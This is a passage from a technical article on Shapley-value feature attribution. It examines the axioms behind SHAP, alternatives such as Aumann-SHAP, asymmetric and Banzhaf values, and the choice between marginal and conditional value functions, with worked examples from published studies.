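All these calculations use the model's output only when each variable has either its baseline value or its actual value. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) computes the dividends as usual, but uses the model's outputs at values in between to decide how to split each dividend, instead of splitting it equally. The paper applies this to counterfactual explanations, which show a declined applicant a changed application that the model would accept. The original application is the baseline, the changed one is the input, and the improvement in score is the amount to divide.

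Suppose each variable in a coalition has a slider that moves from its original value to its new one. For any position of the sliders, inclusion–exclusion gives the joint effect, which is zero while any slider is at the start and equals the dividend when all of them reach the end. Belahcen and Mussard cut each slider's movement into m steps and treat every step as a player in a new game. They compute each step's Shapley value and add up the values for each variable. With one step per variable, this splits the dividend equally. If the model is smooth, then as the steps shrink, the result approaches what we would get by moving all the sliders together at the same rate and crediting each variable with the growth in the joint effect that its own movement causes.

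The test case is the product x₁x₂², with both variables moving from 0 to 1. The dividend of the pair is 1, and the equal split gives each variable 1/2. Under the new rule, x₁'s share is the average of x₂² at the moments when x₁ takes a step. With m steps per variable, that share is 1/3 + 1/(6m). It is 1/2 for one step and 5/12 for two, and it approaches 1/3 as m grows, while x₂'s share approaches 2/3.

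Belahcen and Mussard call the shares of 1/3 and 2/3 the ground truth and describe the equal split as permanently biased. But those shares are what their own rule gives in the limit, so the test shows that the calculation converges, not that the shares are right. The shares also depend on how the data are recorded. If the dataset contained the square of x₂ instead of x₂, the same model would be a plain product of two variables, and the new rule would give each 1/2.

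The two rules mostly agree on real data. Belahcen and Mussard compared them for 138 applicants with low scores in the German Credit dataset, each paired with a changed application that succeeded. The order of the variables differed in 17 cases, or 12.3 per cent. For one applicant, whose score improved by 0.657, the new rule raised the checking account's share from 0.333 to 0.439 and cut credit history's share from 0.177 to 0.093, which moved credit history from second place to third.

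Much of that shift comes from the dividend of the checking account and credit history as a pair. The article describes both variables as switching from one value to another, and no applicant can have an intermediate value. For such variables, Belahcen and Mussard propose mixing the model's outputs at the two end points instead of running the model on values in between. Using this method for both variables in a pair always splits their dividend equally. The unequal shares therefore presumably come from running the model on applications that could not exist.

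Belahcen and Mussard's most striking result concerns a model that predicts heart disease. They compared two patients, one with the disease and one without, who differed in cholesterol and two exercise-test measurements. The equal split gave cholesterol +0.0034 of the three-way dividend of 0.0103, and the new rule gave it −0.0044. They call the positive share a sign error that could misdirect treatment. This seems overstated for one pair of patients and such a small dividend. Cholesterol's full score also includes its own dividend and its shares of two pair dividends, so it might well have the same sign under both rules.

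## The axioms and what they justify

The usual justification for splitting dividends equally is Shapley's 1953 theorem that only one scoring rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms. A scoring rule takes any game and returns a score for every player, so an axiom can relate the scores in one game to those in another.

### The four axioms

Write φᵢ(v) for player i's score in the game v.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all players) − v(no players).
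- Symmetry: if i and j make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Null player: if i's marginal contribution to every coalition is zero, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Additivity: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w), where v + w gives each coalition the sum of its values in v and w.

Each axiom excludes some rule that satisfies the other three. The Banzhaf index fails only efficiency. Adding the variables in one fixed order and crediting each with the change it makes fails only symmetry. Dividing the total equally among all the variables fails only the null player axiom. Dividing it equally among the variables that are not null fails only additivity. For example, a gets 2 in the model 2a and b gets 1 in the model b, but each gets 1.5 in the sum of the two models, 2a + b.

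### Why only one rule satisfies them

In a unanimity game scaled by a number c, a coalition is worth c if it contains every member of a fixed set T and 0 otherwise. Sarpong and Commey set out how three of the axioms determine the scores in this game. A player outside T never changes the value, so the null player axiom gives it 0. A coalition that lacks two members of T is still worth 0 after either one joins. Any two members of T are therefore interchangeable, and symmetry gives them equal scores. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to c, so each member of T gets c/|T|.

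Every game is a sum of unanimity games, each scaled by its coalition's dividend. (If the empty coalition has a non-zero value, the sum also includes a constant game, in which every player is null and scores 0.) Additivity then requires a player's score to be the sum of its scores in these games. That sum is the Shapley value, Σ d(T)/|T| over the coalitions T that contain the player.

The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. In any order, the players' contributions add up to the total, a null player contributes nothing, and each player's contribution in v + w is the sum of its contributions in v and w. Averaging over orders preserves these three properties. Symmetry holds because, if i and j are interchangeable, i's contribution in any order equals j's contribution in the order where the two swap places. Swapping matches each order with exactly one other, so i and j have the same average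 contribution.

Additivity narrows the possible scores more than the other axioms do. In the three-variable example, no variable is null and no two are interchangeable, so applied to that game alone, the other axioms require only that the scores add up to 10. Scores of 10, 0 and 0 would satisfy them. To exclude those scores, the proof has to apply the same rule to other games, such as the one worth 4 when a and b are both present, and add up the results.

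The theorem can therefore fail if the rule has to cover fewer games. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, notes that the theorem holds for monotone games, where adding a player never lowers the value, but not for strictly monotone games, where adding a player always raises it. A strictly monotone game has no null players, so dividing the total equally among all players also satisfies all four axioms.

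### Young's theorem

In 1985 H. Peyton Young singled out the Shapley value without an axiom about adding games. He kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. This axiom says that if player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in the game v as in the game w, then i's score must be at least as large in v as in w. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) recounts that Young stressed that a weaker condition, marginality, is enough. Marginality requires that a player's score depend only on that player's own marginal contributions.

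Pintér moves through a chain of games to prove that even so weak a condition determines a score, and the method works on the three-variable example. Suppose a rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality, and we want to know what score it gives b.

| Coalition | Original game v | Game w | Game z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 7 | 6 | −3 |
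| a, c | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| b, c | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| a, b, c | 10 | 6 | −3 |

In w, b makes the same marginal contributions as in v (1, 5, −2 and 8), but a and b are now interchangeable. In z, c makes the same marginal contributions as in w (0, −3, −3 and 0), and all three variables are interchangeable. The argument starts from z, whose total is −3, so symmetry and efficiency give each variable −1. By marginality, c also gets −1 in w. The total in w is 6, which leaves 7 for a and b, or 3.5 each. By marginality again, b's Shapley value in v is 3.5. Similar steps determine the scores of a and c.

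Marginality is easier to defend for models than additivity is. If a lender retrains a model and the effect of late payments stays the same in every coalition, there is little reason for the late-payment score to change. But marginality still compares scores across games, and the Shapley value is not the only rule that satisfies it. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (2025), which uses the Shapley value and a Banzhaf measure to quantify how much desirable properties of an economic mechanism conflict, notes that the Banzhaf measure also satisfies marginality. Efficiency excludes the Banzhaf index here.

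### Consistency and a gap in the SHAP argument

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* restated Young's theorem for machine learning, with new names for its axioms. Lundberg and Lee called efficiency "local accuracy" and strong monotonicity "consistency", and they added "missingness", which gives a score of zero to any variable absent from the original input. They claimed that only the Shapley values satisfy these three conditions, because consistency implies symmetry.

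Van Batenburg's (2025) bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, disproves the claim with a rule that credits the variables in one fixed order. Each score is one of the variable's own marginal contributions, so it cannot fall when all of those contributions rise or stay the same. The rule is therefore consistent, and its scores add up to the total. But it violates symmetry. If two variables are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, they are interchangeable, yet the rule gives 1 to whichever joins first and 2 to the other. Lundberg and Lee's proof swaps two variables at a step where the swap is valid only if symmetry is already assumed.

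The thesis identifies further faults in the treatment of missing variables. If a missing variable is interchangeable with a present one, missingness requires the missing variable's score to be zero, and symmetry then requires the same for the present one, so the scores may no longer add up to the output. The printed formula for the scores is also wrong in some cases. For a model with two present variables, one missing variable and a gap of 2 to explain, it gives the present variables 1/2 each instead of 1. The repaired theorem adds symmetry as a fourth condition, restricts symmetry and consistency to the variables that are present, and corrects the formula. Van Batenburg then derives the repaired theorem from Young's theorem.

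This doesn't change the correct Shapley formula, but symmetry must be justified separately, because a rule can have the properties Lundberg and Lee listed and still arbitrarily favour some variables.

### Adding models together

Critics of the original axioms have focused on additivity. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the null player axiom. The objection is that the sum of two games often has no particular meaning.

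The linearity axiom has a practical meaning for some models. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, point out that its Shapley values are the same average of the trees' Shapley values. An analyst can therefore score each tree separately and average the results. Trees also give a natural interpretation of the unanimity games in the uniqueness proof. A leaf adds a fixed amount to the output when several conditions all hold, such as high utilisation and a short credit history. If the applicant meets every condition and the baseline fails every one, that leaf is a scaled unanimity game.

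This defence works when v(S) is an output or an expected output. It fails when v(S) is a variance, because the variance of an average is not the average of the variances. Accuracy is also a difficult case. Svitek, Winnewisser and colleagues concede in *Why Shapley Value and Its Generalizations Are Effective in Economics and Finance* that adding two frequencies of correct classification makes no sense, but they argue that the gain from correct classifications is proportional to their frequency, and that gains can be added. Their argument requires every correct classification to be worth the same, which seems doubtful for one of their own examples, sorting breast X-rays into cancerous and benign.

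For models with several outputs, *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) applies efficiency and additivity to the whole vector of outputs. It notes that a rule must depart from the classical axioms if it lets the scores for one output depend on another output.

Kumar and colleagues also point out that, without additivity, one could divide the total equally among the variables that are not null. In a linear model, a variable that moved the prediction far from its average would then get the same score as one that barely moved it, so they accept that additivity is necessary for meaningful scores in additive models. But they object that the Shapley value does much the same with products. If a model multiplies d independent variables, each with a mean of zero, the expected output is zero until all the variables are known, so each variable gets f(x)/d, whatever its own value.

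With inputs of 10 and 0.1, for instance, the output is 1 and each variable scores 1/2. But adding 1 to the input of 0.1 raises the output to 11, while adding 1 to the input of 10 raises it only to 1.1. The equal scores are still a reasonable division of credit, because replacing either input with its mean reduces the output to zero.

### Symmetry and causal order

Two input variables can be interchangeable in a game even though one of them causes the other. Frye and colleagues define v(S) as the expected output given the variables in S, and show that two variables are then interchangeable when they carry identical information about the output, whatever else is known. In such cases, each variable typically determines the other. They argue that if one causes the other, an analyst might want to give the cause all the credit, which would violate the symmetry axiom.

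Their asymmetric Shapley values keep the formula based on orders but let the analyst choose each order's weight:

φᵢ = Σ w(order) × (i's marginal contribution in that order),

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom survive because they hold in every single order. To emphasise root causes, the analyst allows only orders in which known causes come before their effects. The reverse restriction emphasises immediate causes. With no causal knowledge, all orders get equal weight and the result is the Shapley value.

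One test of asymmetric Shapley values used census data and a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The orderings placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight variables. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value of any variable, worth about 3 percentage points of accuracy. That is a substantial share of the network's 9-point improvement over always guessing the larger class, which would be right 76 per cent of the time. Sex helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, so placing it before them gives it credit that it would otherwise share with them.

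The network and the value function are the same in both calculations, so the new ranking comes entirely from the choice of orders. That choice is easy to defend here, since occupation does not determine sex. But putting a variable first credits it with everything it predicts, including what it predicts only because both have a common cause. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that offers both asymmetric values and causal Shapley values. For the causal values, users must also state which groups of variables are subject to such confounding. Kumar and colleagues consider the sensitivity to prior causal knowledge a significant limitation.

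Symmetry has an awkward consequence when a dataset contains copies of a variable. Suppose a prediction is worth 1 if A and B are both known and 0 otherwise, so each scores 1/2. Now add C, an exact copy of B, so that knowing A and either copy is enough. The Shapley values become 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. The information shared by B and C now gets 1/3 of the credit instead of 1/2, and A gets the difference, although the prediction is the same.

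Kumar and colleagues write that asymmetric values avoid this because, if C is a known effect of B, C scores zero and the other scores stay as they were. C does score zero, but whether the other scores stay the same depends on how the orders are weighted. Three orders put B before C (ABC, BAC and BCA), and B comes before A in two of them. With equal weights, A therefore still gets 2/3 and B only 1/3. To restore 1/2 each, the analyst would have to choose weights that make A and B equally likely to come first, for example by always placing C directly after B.

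### Unequal orders and unequal splits

Every choice of weights on the orders produces scores with the right total. Together, these scores form the Weber set, named after Robert Weber. In the three-variable example, c can have any score from −3 to 3, although the scores of a and b have to adjust. Il Idrissi and colleagues observe that the equal weights behind the Shapley value are the distribution with the greatest entropy, so they assume as little as possible about the order. This seems a better defence of symmetry than fairness, and it also gives a reason to abandon symmetry when the analyst knows something about the order.

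The Harsanyi set comes from changing the split of each dividend instead. Let λᵢ(T) be player i's fraction of the dividend of T. The fractions cannot be negative, they add up to 1 over the members of T, and the score is

φᵢ = Σ λᵢ(T) d(T).

Setting λᵢ(T) = 1/|T| gives the Shapley value. A rule based on orders also fits this formula, with λᵢ(T) equal to the probability that i arrives last among the members of T. The path rule of Belahcen and Mussard is not in the Harsanyi set, because it gave cholesterol a negative share of a positive dividend.

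Some Harsanyi rules do not correspond to any choice of orders. Suppose a rule assigns the whole dividend of a and b to a, that of b and c to b, and that of a and c to c, and splits the joint dividend of all three equally. In the example, this gives a, b and c scores of 8, 0 and 2, which add up to 10. To get the same result from orders, a would always have to arrive after b, b after c, and c after a, which is impossible. The rule still satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, so the statement by Frye and colleagues that asymmetric Shapley values are the only ones to satisfy these three axioms is too strong.

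This rule can give a negative score to a variable that never lowers the output. For example, if the output is 1 when c is present with a or b or both, a gets −1/3. Excluding such rules requires a further condition. In *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018) use one they call reasonableness. Together with efficiency and linearity, it allows only weighted averages of a special class of allocations.

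### Whether the scores have to add up

The lender has to divide a gap, so its scores must satisfy efficiency. For other uses, it is less clear that the scores should sum to a particular total. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes the values that are possible when efficiency is not required. A probabilistic value is any weighted average of a player's marginal contributions, and it always satisfies the linearity and null player axioms. If symmetry is also required, a coalition's weight can depend only on its size, and the value is called a semivalue.

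The Banzhaf value is the semivalue that gives every coalition the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all the coalitions S without i. In the example, a's marginal contributions are 2, 6, 2 and 12, which average 5.5. The two obvious scores, each variable alone and leave-one-out, are semivalues as well. With three variables the four rules differ only in how much weight they put on arriving first, in the middle or last.

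| Rule | First | Middle | Last | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each variable alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5.5 | 3 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 23 |

Shapley's theorem implies that the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue, meaning the only one whose scores always sum to the total. If the analyst does not need that property, the axioms give no reason to prefer the Shapley value to other semivalues.

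*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that requiring scores to add up to a fixed total can distort importance when variables are correlated or interact, which makes the scores a poor basis for selecting variables. In the copied-variable example, someone who dropped the lowest of the scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 might discard both B and C and lose the whole prediction. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) discusses a compromise called γ-efficiency, in which the scores add up to a number γ that need not be the usual total.

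Kumar and colleagues draw an objection from the philosophy of explanation. A beetle's wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations, and this beetle carries both. Peter Lipton argued that the temperature is the better explanation, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. This is the same game as the example with the copied variable, so the Shapley value gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. Leave-one-out gives 1 to the temperature and 0 to each mutation, which matches Lipton's answer. Dividing credit therefore doesn't help someone who wants to know what was necessary.

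Il Idrissi and colleagues, by contrast, regard efficiency as the only axiom that matters for explaining models, because it connects the scores to the quantity under study. They suggest that SHAP's appeal comes more from decomposing a prediction than from the way Shapley's formula does it. That is a good reason to want an efficient rule, but it doesn't single out Shapley's, since the Weber and Harsanyi sets contain infinitely many efficient rules.

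### A variable that the model ignores

All four axioms apply to a game that has already been defined. Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that they govern only the aggregation of 2ⁿ coalition values into n scores, not the choice of value function. No aggregation rule can make up for a badly chosen value function.

In their example, three variables have normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is f = X₁ + X₂, which does not use X₃, but X₃ has a correlation of ρ with X₁. Let v(S) be the share of the output's variance that the variables in S can predict. The null player axiom does not apply to X₃ in this game, because knowing X₃ helps to predict X₁. Its marginal contribution is ρ²/2 to any coalition without X₁ and zero to any coalition with X₁. Coalitions without X₁ have half of the Shapley weight, so X₃ scores ρ²/4. X₂ scores 1/2, and X₁ gets the remaining 1/2 − ρ²/4. With a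 correlation of 0.9, X₃ scores about 0.20 and X₁ about 0.30.

Proportional marginal effects, which Il Idrissi and colleagues credit to Herin and co-authors, give 1/2, 1/2 and 0 instead. They are also efficient, but they divide the loss from removing variables proportionally instead of equally. With two variables, each share is proportional to the variable's leave-one-out score. Removing X₃ from the full set loses nothing, so X₃ gets 0 for any value of ρ.

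The method has its own difficulty when the correlation is nearly perfect. At ρ = 0.99 it still gives 1/2 to X₁ and 0 to X₃, but at ρ = 1 X₁ and X₃ are interchangeable, so any symmetric rule must give them equal scores. Near that point, the result depends on the leave-one-out score of X₁, which is only about 0.01 at ρ = 0.99 and would be hard to distinguish from zero in a small dataset. Il Idrissi and colleagues also report that proportional marginal effects measure importance more accurately than Shapley values on real data with strong correlations. But they say that attribution has no ground truth, so it is unclear what "accurately" means here.

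Changing the value function would remove the credit for X₃ without changing the rule. If the analyst draws the absent variables independently of the present ones, adding X₃ doesn't change any coalition's value, so X₃ is a null player and its Shapley value is zero.

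## What it means for a variable to be absent

Analysts commonly use one of three rules to supply values for absent variables. Here, x is the input to explain and X is a record picked at random from the data.

The single-baseline function is the rule from the three-variable example, which takes every absent value from one reference input r:

v(S) = f(x on S, r elsewhere).

The marginal function takes the absent values from a random record and averages the outputs:

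v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)].

The conditional function also averages over records, but only over those that match x on the variables in S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X = x on S].

Suppose a credit model uses age and income, the applicant is 70, and the coalition contains only age. The marginal function combines the age of 70 with the incomes of applicants of every age, while the conditional function uses only the incomes of 70-year-olds.

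Researchers also call the marginal function "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the conditional function "observational" or "on-manifold". Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, prove that the two functions give the same scores when the variables are independent, because the present variables then carry no information about the absent ones. When the variables are correlated, the scores can differ even for the simplest models.

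Suppose the model is f = x₁, which ignores its second input. Both variables are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (1, 1).

| Coalition | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and marginal games differ only in the value they assign to the coalition {x₂}. Among records with x₂ = 1, the average of x₁ is 0.8, so learning x₂ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8. In the conditional game, x₂ adds 0.8 when it is included first and nothing when it is included second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. x₁ adds 1 when it is included first and 0.2 when it is included second, so its Shapley value is 0.6. In the marginal game, the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

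A single baseline of (0, 0) also gives scores of 1 and 0, while a baseline of (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5 and 0, because the model's output at that baseline is only 0.5 below the output being explained.

### One prediction, five sets of scores

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, adapted Datta and colleagues' example of a moving company to compare published methods. Their model recommends an applicant only if the applicant is male and lifts well. In the data, 50 per cent of applicants are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who do not, and 10 per cent are women who do not. The table shows how each method explains the recommendation of a man who lifts well.

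| Source of absent values | Male | Good lifter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline: a woman who does not lift well | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.028 | 0.472 | 0.5 |
| Marginal | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Marginal, with each variable drawn separately | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The values in each row are exact Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms in that row's game. Merrick and Taly link the last four rows to SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it, to KernelSHAP (an estimator in the SHAP software), to Datta and colleagues, and to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude from such differences that Shapley's uniqueness theorem cannot justify any one of these methods over the others.

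The model treats its two inputs alike, but three of the rows give lifting at least six times as much credit as being male. This is because nine applicants in ten are men, so being male does little to distinguish this applicant from the average. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend a similar asymmetry, arguing that a value close to its mean contributes little to an output's distance from the mean.

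Scores called "SHAP values" can come from different functions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* defines SHAP values with the conditional function, but its general-purpose estimator assumes independent variables and therefore computes marginal scores. The original version of TreeSHAP, the estimator for decision trees, is harder to classify. Kumar and colleagues list it as conditional, but in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) found that its scores roughly tracked the marginal ones. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the original TreeSHAP assumed "the distribution generated by the tree".

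### Choosing a comparison

Merrick and Taly prove that marginal scores are averages of single-baseline scores. This follows from additivity, because the marginal function averages the single-baseline games over all the records. In the hiring example, comparing the applicant with a woman who does not lift well gives 0.5 to each variable. Comparing him with a man who does not lift well gives 0 to being male and 1 to lifting, and comparing him with another strong man gives 0 to both. With weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the averages are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, as in the table.

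A marginal score is therefore an average over many comparisons, and it can hide how much they differ. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals and explained a prediction of 210. The hour of the day had an average score of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature, but it had the largest absolute score in more than 60 per cent of the comparisons. The hour raised the prediction relative to some records and lowered it relative to others, so its scores mostly cancelled.

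Narrowing the comparison group can make an explanation more useful. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a rejected loan applicant a default score of 0.28. When they compared the application with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00 to two decimal places. When they compared it with accepted applications only, the three variables received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts received the largest share in both comparisons. The applicant presumably wants to know what separated this application from the successful ones, and including other rejected applications obscures that.

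A badly chosen reference group can produce scores that are largely uninformative about the person. For a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, Merrick and Taly drew every reference value uniformly from its possible range. The gap to explain was about −0.75, and capital gains alone received −0.79, although the person, like more than 90 per cent of people in the dataset, had none. Uniform draws almost never produce a gain of exactly zero, so the method compared this person with imaginary people who nearly all had capital gains.

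Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that the baseline for a declined applicant should match the applicant on anything they cannot change, such as age. Those variables then score zero, and the explanation covers only the rest. This baseline is useful for advising applicants, but an auditor who used it could not detect a model that penalised people for their age.

### Whether an unused variable may receive credit

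In the model f = x₁, the conditional function gives 0.4 to a variable that the formula does not contain. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. They distinguish a person's actual attributes from the numbers entered into the program. The attributes may cause one another or share a cause, but changing one input number leaves the others as they were. To measure an input's effect, they therefore propose setting it to a chosen value and letting the others vary as they normally do. In the notation of causal inference, the result is the expected output under do(X = x on S), which for a program equals the marginal function. The calculation requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world, because the program's inputs are the only causes of its output that matter here.

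Janzing and colleagues give the example f = x₁, with two variables that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. At (1, 1), the gap between the output and its average is 1/2, and the conditional function gives 1/4 to each variable, even though f ignores x₂. They therefore regard the marginal calculation in SHAP as the correct one, although Lundberg and Lee had presented it as an approximation. In their view, researchers who try to estimate the conditional function more accurately are making SHAP worse.

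The conditional function can also make a biased model look fairer than it is. Suppose the moving company's model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of strength. For the man in the example, the conditional function gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, because all the good lifters in the data are men and so anyone who lifts well is certain to be recommended. The marginal function gives 0.10 and 0, which shows that the model uses only sex.

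Frye and colleagues argue for the conditional function because it uses only inputs that can occur. Two models that give the same output on every real record get the same conditional scores, but their marginal scores can differ completely. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output on every record. The marginal function gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second, while the conditional function divides it equally between the two variables in both models.

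They tested this on census data with a neural network that predicted income. They adjusted the network so that it stopped responding to the entry for sex but made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, but the two networks had similar conditional scores because the other variables carried much of the same information.

Each score reflects a real property of the adjusted network. The network no longer reads the entry for sex, which is enough for someone checking the program. But it still classifies men and women almost exactly as the original did, which matters more to the people being classified. A conditional score can reveal this indirect dependence, but it cannot prove that the model uses a variable.

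Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, recommend choosing between marginal and conditional scores according to their purpose. An applicant who wants to change a model's decision needs marginal scores, which are true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease cares little about one fitted model and needs conditional scores, which are true to the data.

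They supported the first recommendation with a logistic regression trained on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's variables by marginal score and by conditional score, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another, in each order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster in the marginal order. This was almost certain to happen, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, a variable's marginal score is exactly the reduction that comes from setting it to its average.

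In a better test, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by summing their values and adding noise. They then fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep a few variables from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did, because it also credited dropped genes that were correlated with those the model had kept.

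But Chen and colleagues achieved similar results with marginal scores and a different regression, the elastic net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated variables. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional scores took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the data might therefore do better by changing the model and keeping the marginal function.

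Frye and colleagues give a more general reason to connect conditional scores with the data. If a model predicts the true probability of each outcome, its conditional value for S is the true probability given only the variables in S. They checked this with a random forest that used ten yes-or-no variables about drug use to predict whether someone had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those variables and divided the forests' accuracy among the variables. The shares agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest. This agreement isn't guaranteed for a poor model, because its conditional values are still averages of its own outputs.

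### Inputs that never occur

The marginal function combines values from different records, and some of the combinations are impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three inputs, where the third is the product of the other two. When the third is absent, the marginal function replaces it with a value from another record, which will almost never equal the product. The model learned nothing about such inputs in training, but its outputs on them still affect the explanation. This reliance on impossible inputs also makes marginal explanations open to manipulation.

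This does more harm in some models than in others. A linear model extrapolates in a straight line, so its marginal scores remain easy to interpret. Neural networks and tree ensembles can behave unpredictably outside their training data.

Frye and colleagues measured the problem in a setting where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 records, each with 20 variables. In normal records, every variable was a noisy reading of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the 1 per cent that were outliers, the first five variables were noisy readings of the opposite number. An isolation forest, which detects outliers with decision trees, identified every outlier. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five variables.

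Marginal scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the readings had very little noise and for two-thirds when they had the most. Conditional scores failed far less often. The hybrids caused the errors. If a coalition contains ten normal readings near 0 and the other values come from a record with readings near 1, the mixture looks like an outlier even though the coalition contains none of the five odd variables. Normal variables then get credit for the detection.

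This is strong evidence against marginal scores for outlier detection, where the model is meant to react to unusual combinations. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of conditional scores in practice, because Frye and colleagues knew the formula that generated the data and could sample from the exact conditional distributions, which an analyst with real data cannot do.

### Rare values and duplicated variables

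The conditional function needs a separate distribution for every coalition, so ten variables require up to 1,024 distributions. The obvious way to estimate each one is to average over the matching records, but when measurements are detailed, the only match may be the record being explained.

Sundararajan and Najmi show how this can fail badly. Suppose every value in a record is unique to it. The empty coalition's value is the average output, but any other coalition matches only the record itself, so its value is f(x). The first variable added therefore gets the whole difference between f(x) and the average output. Each variable comes first equally often, so all the variables get equal scores, whatever the model does. Their example uses data on 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that used only three of the ten variables. Adding a tiny amount of noise makes every measurement unique, which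 gives all ten variables the same score.

Analysts can accept approximate matches instead, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be. They can also fit a model of the data, which adds another source of error. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the conditional function as standard but notes that the conditional distributions are typically unknown. Estimation remains an active research topic, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops a new estimator for the conditional function.

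Perfect estimates would still leave the problem of duplicated variables. Kumar and colleagues derive general formulas for what happens when an analyst adds an exact copy. As an example, let v(A) = 2, v(B) = 4 and v(A, B) = 12, with the empty coalition worth 0. The Shapley values are

A: (2 + 8)/2 = 5 and B: (4 + 10)/2 = 7.

Now add C, a copy of B. Knowing C is as good as knowing B, and knowing both adds nothing. A's marginal contribution is 2 if it arrives first and 8 if either copy is already present. It arrives first in a third of the orders, so its score becomes

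2/3 + 16/3 = 6.

The remaining 6 is divided equally between B and C, so each gets 3. A's score has risen from 5 to 6 and B's has fallen from 7 to 3, which makes A's score twice B's.

A's extra credit comes from the new dividends. Before the copy was added, the dividends were 2 for A, 4 for B and 6 for the pair. The copy, C, adds dividends of 4 for C, 6 for A and C, −4 for B and C, and −6 for all three. These add up to zero, so the total remains 12, but A receives half of the 6 and a third of the −6, a net gain of 1.

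The earlier example of copied variables had the same pattern, but with the conditional function, the model does not have to use the copy, C, or even take it as an input. The analyst only has to list C as a player. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B were a protected attribute, two fairness audits of the same model could therefore disagree if only one included B's copy. With the marginal function, a copy that the model ignores always scores zero and does not change the other scores. Copies that the model uses still divide the credit.

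In a real example with partly redundant variables, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which was not an input to the model, to the list of players, it received conditional credit and reduced the relative importance of the other variables.

Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that conditional scores violate additivity also results from the choice of players. Their example adds the models y² and x, and they explain the sum with two players but each separate model with only one. If both variables are players throughout, the scores are additive because conditional expectations are additive. Their input is x = 5 and y = 5, which they treat as very rare. With both variables as players, y scores 11.25 for the model y², 2 for the model x and 13.25 for the sum.

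### How dividends depend on absence

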